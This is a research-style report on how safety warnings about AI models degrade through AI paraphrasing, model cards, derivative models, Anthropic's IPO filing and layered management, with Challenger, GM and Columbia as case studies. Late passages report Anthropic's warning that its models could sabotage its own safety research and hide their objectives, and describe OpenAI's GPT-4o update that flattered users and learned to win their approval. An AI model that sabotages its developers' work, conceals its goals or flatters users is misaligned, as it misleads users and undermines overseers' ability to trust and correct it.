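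Belem and colleagues tested how newer models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed the original's degree of certainty. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the medical sentences it paraphrased, compared with 29% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers told models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported, the share of news-style rewrites that changed certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often, which removed the bias, but someone relying on one sentence could still be misled.

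An AI model also did the scoring in this study. It matched the average human judgement more closely than a typical rater did, but the raters often disagreed, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The rates were much lower when models rewrote whole radiology reports, at 2% to 5% of sentences, although the method for scoring whole documents had been checked less.

Repeated paraphrasing can make matters worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash retold a 195-word news story about a library renovation 100 times. Of the 26 facts and qualifications the researchers tracked, 8.8 survived on average. The name of the city always survived, while hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one retelling.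 People who read the results of such chains found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. When AI retold them, all ten drifted toward the same moderate confidence. Retelling may therefore make a tentative finding sound too strong and a firm instruction, such as "never use this for children", sound too weak.

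Those chains began with an instruction to share "the important parts", which left the model to decide what was important. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) instead told models to pass on the complete message, which contained 12 facts about a task, such as deadlines and prohibitions. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts after six steps, whatever format it used. When the instruction also said to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, the strong model kept them all. A much smaller model kept 61% to 82%. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) similarly reports that messages in another AI telephone game drifted faster once the researchers removed an instruction to pass them on "as accurately as possible".

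So a capable model can preserve a warning if explicitly instructed to. Specifying what to keep may work better than asking for accuracy in general. That would explain why Zeng's instruction helped and the one in Peters and Chin-Yee's study backfired, though nobody has compared the two directly. But most handovers require a shorter version for a different reader, which is closer to the conditions in which the hedges disappeared.

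Developers can also have AI write the documentation. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the research papers behind published AI models and datasets and asked them to write model cards or data cards. They scored the results against 2,541 reference cards, which also drew on code repositories and Hugging Face pages. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, rarely invented anything, but its model cards left out 21% of the fields that the reference cards filled in. GPT-5-Mini scored nearly as well for faithfulness but left out 78% of the fields. A reader who checked each sentence of such a card against the paper would find few errors and might not realise how much was missing.

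The gaps were largest where a safety warning might belong. Across all the models, cards covered more than 70% of the reference fields for basic details and performance, but less than half of those for ethical considerations. Papers contain less about ethics, so those fields are harder to fill in. Giving the best model the repository and web page as extra sources for 100 cards barely changed its scores. AI models also wrote the reference cards, and people checked a sample of them, so the reference cards may have some of the same gaps. An AI-written card is a reasonable first draft, but somebody who knows the test results should go through the empty fields.

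### A simple model of the losses

A little arithmetic shows why the number of steps matters. If each restatement keeps a warning with probability r, the chance that it survives n restatements is:

chance of survival = rⁿ

If each person keeps four warnings out of five (r = 0.8), only about 41% remain after four steps (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so most of the warnings are lost.

A warning can also arrive incomplete. Suppose each of its four parts has a 90% chance of surviving each step. A single part survives four steps 66% of the time, but all four parts survive only 19% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16). These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual survival rate for warnings inside AI companies. The small model in Zeng's experiment kept an average of about 92% of the facts per step in its worst format, and at that rate 27% of four-part warnings would arrive complete.

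The calculation assumes that the parts of a warning are lost independently, but a manager who cuts a whole paragraph loses all four at once. If the parts always survived or vanished together, 66% of warnings would arrive whole instead of 19%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. The survival rate also changes along the way. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, about nine of the 26 details (34%) remained after 100 steps, and nearly all the losses happened in the first 20. At a constant rate, about 21 details would have remained after those 20 steps. Fragile details are lost early, so a company that wants to keep the hedges and conditions in its warnings should concentrate on the first few handovers.

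When a hospital goes back to the evaluator's original finding after three restatements, the warning has to survive one step instead of four, which raises its chance of survival in the first example from 41% to 80%. Reading the original is also the only reliable way to catch an error from an earlier restatement. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through a chain, the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, because nothing else in the message indicated the right one.

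Jagiello and Hills gave the original articles to the sixth person in some of their chains. That person distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for people who saw only the previous message. But the messages about nuclear energy stayed about as negative, so seeing the originals made the details more accurate without changing the overall impression. A buyer who has already heard that a product is safe may likewise understand the details of its test results without changing that impression.

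The reader also has to understand the original. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, workers who knew more about the medical topic lost fewer facts when they summarised the abstract directly. An abstract is itself a restatement, and *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that one AI model usually read a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. A link back to the evidence should therefore lead to the test finding, with its conditions and uncertainties, and name someone who can explain it.

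## What AI developers write down, and for which reader

Researchers have examined thousands of model cards to find out how often developers write down warnings. Their answers vary because some counted headings, some counted words, and a few looked for information a reader could act on.

### How many cards mention safety

Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards in 2024. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that cards describe a model's limitations and evaluation poorly. Later audits covered fewer cards but looked more closely at safety.

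Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and rated each of 11 topics as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and uses to avoid, often superficially. The paper also states that safety-critical topics often fall below 50%, but the only such figure it gives is about 20% for interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a model produces its outputs.

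Readers may also struggle to find information that a card does contain. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. A hospital comparing ten models by searching their cards for a "limitations" heading could miss limitations listed under other names.

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or modify the model.

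| What the model had | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A reference to an acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Some developers have an acceptable use policy but don't mention it where users would look. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues didn't count it. Including it would raise the share of models counted as having a policy from 21% to about 40%, but someone who downloads a Qwen model might still never learn that the policy exists.

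Within the top 500 models, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained, even though more people depend on the popular models. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety keywords, while Qwen cards tended to contain few.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did find a link with popularity in a much larger sample of 66,909 models. The most popular tenth had longer cards, more code examples and more links than the bottom 80%. Both results can be right, because Chae and colleagues compared only models at the very top, while the popular group in the larger study had 6,690 models. But none of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues measured concerns limitations or safety, so the extra length could be installation instructions.

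### Why a keyword is not a warning

The 75.2% figure for safety-specific fields appears to come from a keyword search. Chae and colleagues took their keywords from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards agency, and counted a card under a category if it contained at least one of that category's words. Some of the words are so common that a card can match without mentioning any risk:

| An ordinary phrase in a model card | Keyword it contains | Risk category it counts towards |
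|---|---|---|
| "strong coding capabilities" | capabilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and also information security |
| "install it in a Python environment" | environment | Environmental impacts |
| "we trained it on synthetic data" | synthetic | Obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| "code for replication" | replication | Intellectual property |

A card containing only these four phrases would count towards five risk categories. Dangers from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material came second among the categories, with 256 models, ahead of harmful bias with 183. It seems unlikely that so many developers had written about nuclear weapons, and this way of counting may help explain the high ranking.

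The search can also miss a good warning, such as "The assistant misplaced the decimal point in 14 of 200 handwritten doses", which contains none of the keywords. But with a list this broad, false matches are probably the larger problem, so 75.2% likely overstates how many cards contain a useful warning. The result for the other 124 models is more informative. If the figure does rest on the keyword list, the documentation for about a quarter of the most-downloaded open models contained none of these common words.

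Many cards that discuss safety are still of little practical use. Chae and colleagues criticize disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", which developers give without describing their tests or the failures they saw. That disclaimer applies to almost any language model, and it leaves out when the failure occurs, how large it is and what to do about it, so a programmer can't use it to choose between two models or decide what to test. A more useful entry would give the share of harmful requests that the model refuses when a user asks directly, and the share it refuses when the user presents the same requests as part of a story.

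Reading the cards is more informative than counting words, but it takes longer, so the samples are small. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn mostly from AI ethics guidelines. All ten explained the quality of the model's data, training or results. Six assessed the risks of using the model: four of the five chosen from cards that earlier studies had praised, and two of the five chosen from models trending on Hugging Face. Ten cards are too few to estimate a rate for all of Hugging Face, especially when half come from a list of good examples.

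Puhlfürß and colleagues also treat assessing a risk and advising users how to reduce it as separate requirements. An audit that combined the two could give full marks to a card that describes a dosing error but omits the advice to have a pharmacist check the dose.

### From a model to its derivatives

Developers often build new models by modifying existing ones. A company might fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further) on its own customer emails. Someone else might then compress the result to run on a laptop. Each of them can publish a new model card that leaves out a warning from the previous one.

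Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. About two-thirds of the models had a card, with a median length of 238 words. When a parent model and its derivative both had cards, the derivative's card was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, roughly half as long.

Laufer and colleagues found the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the cards of about 30% of derivative models. It appeared in cards for fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), but not in those for compressed or merged models. They suspect that fine-tuning software writes the text. Such software can easily record the training settings, but not a failure that nobody has tested for.

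The study measured the length of cards and did not track particular warnings. A derivative's card might be shorter because its author replaced the parent's benchmark tables with a link, which would lose little information. The average may also depend heavily on a few well-documented base models, since a parent with hundreds of derivatives presumably counts once for each of them. To measure the loss directly, someone would have to list the warnings in a sample of parent cards and check whether the derivatives' cards repeat them.

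Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so even if a developer copies the parent's card in full, the refusal rate on it may be wrong for the derivative. Chae and colleagues therefore state in their proposed card template that safety properties apply only to the release that was tested. The developer of the derivative has to repeat the important tests, or at least state that the old results may no longer hold.

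Licences are easier to track from one model to the next than warnings because each model has a single licence label. The label changed in 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the 20 most common licences that matched the direction of 84% of these changes. The order runs broadly from licences with commercial terms or limits on use to licences without them.

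Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, restricts some uses, including sexually explicit content. It also requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a derivative to include the agreement. When developers changed the licence on a derivative, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard software licences that don't restrict use. Someone who downloads one of these derivatives to build a chatbot could reasonably conclude from the licence label that Google's limits don't apply.

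This is the clearest evidence in the study that a particular instruction can disappear between a model and its derivative. But it concerns legal terms, and people may treat safety warnings differently. Laufer and colleagues think pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Developers have less reason to remove a warning about dosing errors on purpose, though they could easily leave it out by accident.

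### What the largest developers publish

Leading developers write far more than the typical Hugging Face user. Late in 2025, Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation for five of their models and found that each company emphasised different subjects:

| Model | What its documentation emphasised |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Safety tests, including work by outside organisations, biological and cyber risks, and deception |
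| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Risks from models acting on their own, attempts to cheat on tests, and studies of the model's inner workings |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability and safety tests |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attack and possible misuse |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, safeguards, compression and fine-tuning |

A buyer comparing how often the five models deceive their users would therefore have found much more material for some than for others. The subjects covered have also changed as models have become more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, for example, includes the British finding about attacks on outside targets, which matters mainly for models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

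Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated audit. Software searched for public documentation on 50 models, and three AI models rated what it found by majority vote. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

The biggest gap was in documentation about deception, which lost 148 of a possible 200 points (74%) across the 50 models, at four points per model. Documentation about hallucinations lost 62% of its points, and documentation about child safety lost 58%. Some of the models process images, so not every test would have made sense for them. The ratings measure how fully a company describes its testing, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could score well. The whole exercise cost less than $3, so a regulator or a large customer could afford to repeat it every month.

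Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index also scores major developers on what they disclose. Mamirov and colleagues point out that its May 2024 edition relied on information the developers supplied. Asking developers can produce fuller answers than searching the web, but an automated search comes closer to what a hospital would find on its own.

Some companies now publish assessments that cover more than one model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) runs to more than 100 pages. It goes beyond the company's system cards by covering models that Anthropic uses only internally, describing the safeguards around its models and giving an overall judgement of each risk.

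The report shows how a company can summarise evidence without hiding it. Anthropic discusses over 45 pages whether a model with access to an organisation's systems might sabotage its work, and the summary table rates this risk "Very low but not negligible". The table rates the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapon "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A board member who reads only the table learns that the second rating is less certain, and anyone who doubts either rating can read the reasoning in the same document. One appendix is redacted, so outsiders cannot check everything.

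The report covers only four types of catastrophic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, has a similar focus. According to Chae and colleagues, the law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

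Only a few models are known or expected to exceed that threshold, and all of them are closed: their developers keep the weights private. Most open-weight models on Hugging Face therefore fall outside the law. The EU's documentation rules have a lower threshold for the riskiest models, but exempt most others released under free and open-source licences. An assistant that misplaces decimal points could kill a patient without posing a catastrophic risk to society, so a hospital probably can't rely on this part of the Californian law to learn about the problem.

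### What Anthropic tells investors and users

Companies have a strong legal reason to warn investors. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a prospectus that lists its "risk factors", or what could go wrong. Lawyers write this list to hold up in court if a shareholder sues. The front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, directs investors to the risk factors before they buy.

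In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Reading the 69,800 words at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours, so few Claude users are likely to find the parts that affect them.

Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, a newsletter about AI documentation, tested whether those parts appear anywhere more convenient. Ball picked six risks that would matter to a user, a parent or a business customer, then looked for each one in Anthropic's help pages, privacy pages and research posts. The scores added up to 6 out of 12:

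| Score | What Ball found | Number of risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A page for users gives the same specific fact | 1 |
| 1 | Users get a weaker version, or the fact is public only on a research page | 4 |
| 0 | The fact appears only in the prospectus | 1 |

Hallucination got the full score. A help page explains why Claude can give false answers and advises users to check anything important. Ball notes that most AI companies already disclose this problem.

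The age rules are a more worrying case. According to Ball, the prospectus tells investors that Anthropic's age checks have let minors through. The help page for parents describes systems for detecting users under 18, an email to disabled accounts and a way to verify age, but doesn't mention past failures. A parent who reads it could reasonably decide that a child's use of Claude needs no further supervision.

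Another of the six risks concerns four cybersecurity incidents, which Anthropic described in a research post in September. The two help pages Ball discusses date from March and May, so they could not have linked to the post. A company could prevent this kind of gap by checking its help pages whenever it publishes a safety finding.

The total score depends heavily on Ball's choices. Ball gave a research post only one point even when it contained more detail than the prospectus, reasoning that a user who never finds the post learns nothing from it. This lowered the score for two risks, and giving them full marks would raise the total to 8 out of 12. One person chose the six risks, wrote the rule and did the scoring, and replacing a single risk could change the total by up to two points. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how many of Anthropic's warnings reach users, and the age-check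 example is stronger evidence.

Ball's broader theory is that AI companies describe risks more specifically to readers who are further from the harm. Six examples from one company cannot establish this, and the hallucination page does not fit it. The age-check example is consistent with the theory, since the investors who learned about the failures were not the people deciding whether a child should use Claude.

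Ball also treats the prospectus as the full account, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the original filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". In Mowshowitz's reading, the filing mentions existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity) only briefly and in the passive voice, and it treats most problems of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) as fairly ordinary.

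Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, had almost the opposite reaction, calling the risk factors perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public. The two writers were probably making different comparisons. Other companies rarely warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Nolan also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. A general statement that such risks exist sounds mild next to that estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, treats the difference between Anthropic's messages to investors and its other rhetoric as one of the main things to learn from the filing.

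The prospectus and the February risk report both raise the possibility that Claude could sabotage Anthropic's own work, so they can be compared directly. In the passages that Nolan quotes, Anthropic tells investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It warns that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work". It adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

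Those passages explain what could go wrong and why it may become harder to detect, but they don't estimate how likely it is. The risk report does, calling the risk "very low but not negligible". The two documents don't necessarily contradict each other, because Anthropic wrote them eight months apart and its models improved in between. But an investor who reads only the quoted passages cannot judge the size of the risk, and a researcher who reads only the February report may be relying on an outdated estimate.

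Mowshowitz and Ball also read different versions of the prospectus. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic added text about AI safety in early November. Mowshowitz had already written his review by then, while Ball used an amendment from 17 November. The additions may have answered some of Mowshowitz's criticism. If they did not, Ball's score is too high, because leaving a danger out of the prospectus could not lower it.

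## From technical staff to the people who decide on release

Before a company publishes anything about a new model, somebody has to decide whether to release it. That person has rarely run the tests, so they depend on what technical staff report, often through several layers of management. The fullest records of how warnings get lost along the way come from older industries, where official investigators could read the memos and question the people who wrote them.

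### Challenger and the reporting levels

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed. A warning about the joints had to pass through four levels to reach the people who approved launches. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, was at Level IV, project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at Level III, the head of the shuttle programme at Level II, and NASA headquarters at Level I.

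Engineers knew about the joint flaw years before the first shuttle flew. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), a 1977 test showed that the joints opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. Marshall engineers warned in a 1978 memo that leaks could lead to "catastrophic failure" and objected again in a 1979 memo. The commission found no reply to either.

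NASA's classification of the joint added to the confusion. In 1980 the agency listed it as "1R", where the R meant that the joint had a backup. In the same entry, NASA admitted that nobody knew whether that backup, a second ring, would seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. Marshall dropped the R in 1982, but some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still had it long afterwards, and several managers still believed that the backup would nearly always work.

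Cold became part of the warning in February 1985, after a launch the month before with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature until then. Soot had blown past the first ring, and heat had reached the second. The commission's evidence makes it possible to follow what each level heard afterwards:

| Date | Who heard | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 1985 | Marshall's project office (Level III) | Cold makes leaks past the first ring more likely, which is "not desirable but is acceptable" |
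| 21 February 1985 | Headquarters review (Level I) | The damage is "acceptable", partly because of "redundancy" |
| 19 August 1985 | Headquarters staff | A history of all the ring damage, with the conclusion that flying is still safe |
| 15 January 1986 | Review for Challenger's flight (Level I) | Nothing about the rings |
| 27 January, evening | Marshall's project managers (Level III) | Thiokol's engineers advise against launching below 53°F |
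| 28 January, 5 a.m. | Marshall's director | Some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold, and the matter is settled |
| 28 January, launch | Programme head and headquarters (Levels II and I) | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |

The warning lost its mention of cold in the thirteen days between the two February meetings, and "redundancy" came back more than two years after Marshall had removed it from the classification. The 5 a.m. conversation is a clear case of uncertainty absorption, because the director heard the conclusion but not how strong the objections had been. Headquarters did receive a detailed history in the August briefing, but the briefing's conclusions and recommendations contained no warning about cold, and it bypassed Arnold Aldrich, the programme head at Level II.

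NASA also had a formal safeguard. After a first ring failed completely on another flight, Marshall imposed a "launch constraint" in July 1985, which required someone to resolve or justify the problem before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived it six times in a row, and the Rogers Commission found that Levels I and II knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close old problem reports. When the commission's chairman asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed closing a report on a problem nobody had solved, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the proposal, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed anyway.

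The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then took a private break of about half an hour, during which one of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After the break, Thiokol recommended launching. Lund testified that the company normally had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready, but this time it had found itself trying to prove that it was not.

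The managers might have come closer if they had compared flights with ring damage to flights without it. They looked only at the damaged flights, which had happened in both warm and cool weather, although Thiokol and Marshall already had the records of the others. With the undamaged flights included, the joints were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300. A higher-pressure leak test, which NASA adopted for these joints in early 1984, probably caused some of the damage, and all four cold flights came after that change. But among the 15 flights from then on, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones.

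The commission thought that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre, it believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to tell senior officials. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from a similar position but abandoned it. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she describes discovering that the managers' supposed rule violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Each shuttle came home safely and engineers raised the amount of damage they would accept, so damage that nobody had expected gradually became normal. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains that Vaughan also blamed "structural secrecy", a lack of communication between the agency's layers that didn't require anyone to hide anything.

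Much of the testimony fits this account. Mulloy argued that no launch rule mentioned joint temperature, so the disagreement with Thiokol was a Level III matter. Aldrich found that Marshall had not classed ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the reports that would have reached Level II. But the commission cites a NASA requirement to report launch constraints to Level II, which Marshall did not follow. Vaughan's explanation probably accounts for most, but not all, of the failure to report these problems to Level II.

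The disagreement matters because it changes the remedy. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) criticises the assumption that managers are "amoral calculators" whom the threat of punishment will deter. It cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. If managers at an AI company are following the rules when they leave out a failure, threatening them will achieve little. The company would do better to change the rules, for example by requiring the people who approve releases to see every serious failure, including those the team considers solved.

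### The General Motors ignition switch

Engineers at General Motors knew about a dangerous fault but put it in the wrong category. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily, so a heavy key ring could pull the key out of position and stall the engine on the road. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes. The engineers did not realise that the airbags also stopped working.

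GM recalled about 2.6 million cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, about 11 years after the trouble began, and hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*, the investigators conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed more than 41 million documents.

A single engineer approved a switch that fell far below GM's own specification. Valukas told the Senate Commerce Committee that the people investigating the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013. They did know about the stalls. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, the Cobalt's quality manager even experienced one and considered it a convenience issue.

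The first formal report on the Cobalt's switch classed the problem as unrelated to safety. According to Valukas, GM staff reasoned that the driver of a stalled car could still steer to the side of the road (quoted in Center for Auto Safety, 2014). They overlooked drivers who crashed before they got there. Valukas concluded that staff saw the switch as a "customer convenience" issue because they had missed the connection with the airbags (quoted in GM Authority, 2014).

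The category then affected every later decision. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM rejected possible fixes as too costly. Yet GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the inquiry had found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Both statements could be true, because a manager who thinks a fault is merely annoying can refuse to pay for a repair without considering safety.

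GM's warnings to dealers also became weaker. A February 2005 notice mentioned the risk of a "stall", gave the cause and advised customers to remove items from their key rings, according to an inquiry extract published by the Center for Auto Safety (2016). The first draft of a later bulletin also mentioned stalling, but the version GM sent to dealers and the federal regulator that December did not, as CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports. MPR News explains that GM considered "stall" a "hot" word that might suggest a more serious safety problem.

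The December bulletin mentioned heavy key rings and advised lightening them, but left out the failure that would have given drivers a reason to do so. This is closer to withholding information than to honest simplification, because GM chose the wording with the regulator's reaction in mind.

Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, worked out what GM's engineers had missed. While investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers, he found that the switch was in the "accessory" position and the airbags had not deployed, then looked up similar complaints made to the government. He had the advantage of starting from the crash, while GM's engineers started from a report that somebody had already marked as harmless.

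### The Columbia slide

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. During launch, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that engineers had asked for satellite pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but NASA's managers turned them down.

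Engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used slides to explain what the foam might have done. One slide, reproduced in h2g2's *The Columbia Space Shuttle Disaster*, was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy manager could easily take this to mean that the tiles protecting the wing had a margin of safety. The important finding, at the bottom of the slide, was that the piece of foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch pieces used in the tests.

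The accident investigators thought the format was partly to blame. *PowerPoint*, by philogb, quotes a passage in which they describe how explanations and supporting information drop out as a briefing moves up a hierarchy, and conclude that a senior manager might not realise that the slide "addresses a life-threatening situation". Edward Tufte, a specialist in information design whose analysis the investigators used, called the slide "a PowerPoint festival of bureaucratic hyper-rationalism" and added, in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003), that "serious analysis requires serious tools". The investigators also complained that NASA officials kept giving them slides in place of technical reports.

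The slide does not deserve too much of the blame. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says the most compelling reason for the poor communication was that the team assessing the damage had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. A clearer slide would not have supplied the satellite pictures, though it might have led somebody to ask for them again. Engineers can also bury a finding on page 40 of a technical report as easily as on a slide.

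Challenger is a useful comparison because some of the warnings before the accident were in plain prose. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal expert at Thiokol, wrote to Lund that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" and kill people. Another Thiokol manager opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" Both documents were easy to understand, but the flights continued. Clear writing got the warnings to people who had a schedule and a customer to protect. The boundary between those people and the ones who wrote the warnings is the kind Carlile calls pragmatic.

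The Board therefore concentrated on authority. NASA had created a headquarters safety office after Challenger, but its head had no direct control over safety work, and the programmes being checked still funded that work. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, so that it could stop any launch. The Board did not think this arrangement was perfect, but agreed that an independent group needed the power to halt preparations.

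### How AI teams explain models to managers

AI specialists also depend heavily on slides and go-betweens. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) is a case study at IBM based on ten interview sessions with three data scientists and a strategy consultant. Their department built models for other parts of the company and then handed them over.

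One of their main difficulties was that the receiving teams misread how well a model performed. The consultant spent two to three days preparing three slides on precision (the share of the model's positive results that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Afterwards, the audience understood both measures better but still could not connect them with the effect on the business. In the consultant's experience, people used to fixed rules would also insist that a single factor should always produce a match, which is not how a statistical model works.

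An expert in the subject would often explain a problem to the consultant, who translated it for the data scientists. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. They observed that the developers strongly influenced the other team's decisions, because nobody else in the room could explain what the model was doing.

Technical staff have a conflict of interest when they present their own work to management. One data scientist described a presentation as a way to bring management up to speed on an improved algorithm and "hopefully also get them excited about it". The slides had to inform managers and win their support, and a slide about the model's worst failure would only inform them. A company could reduce the conflict by having someone outside the development team present the failures.

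The developers did find methods that worked better. They used examples from problems the other team already cared about, repeated a familiar diagram so that people remembered earlier explanations, and put answers to common questions in a shared document. A manager can also consult such a document after the meeting, when the person who made the slides is not there to explain them.

Piorkowski and colleagues call their findings preliminary because they interviewed only four people, all at one company, and none of the people who received the explanations. A larger study, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* by Nahar and colleagues (2022), interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations and also found that many problems between data scientists and software engineers involved communication and documentation. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and their participants mostly built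 models for particular products, so the findings may not carry over to a laboratory deciding whether to release a general-purpose model to hundreds of millions of people.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

OpenAI has described one such decision in detail. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the next day OpenAI started restoring the earlier version.

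OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the people deciding on release knew beforehand. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Staff with long experience of the models had also talked to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process, and no release test measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

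The numbers were not fully independent of the model's training. The update had introduced an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The trial with users also relied partly on those ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it.

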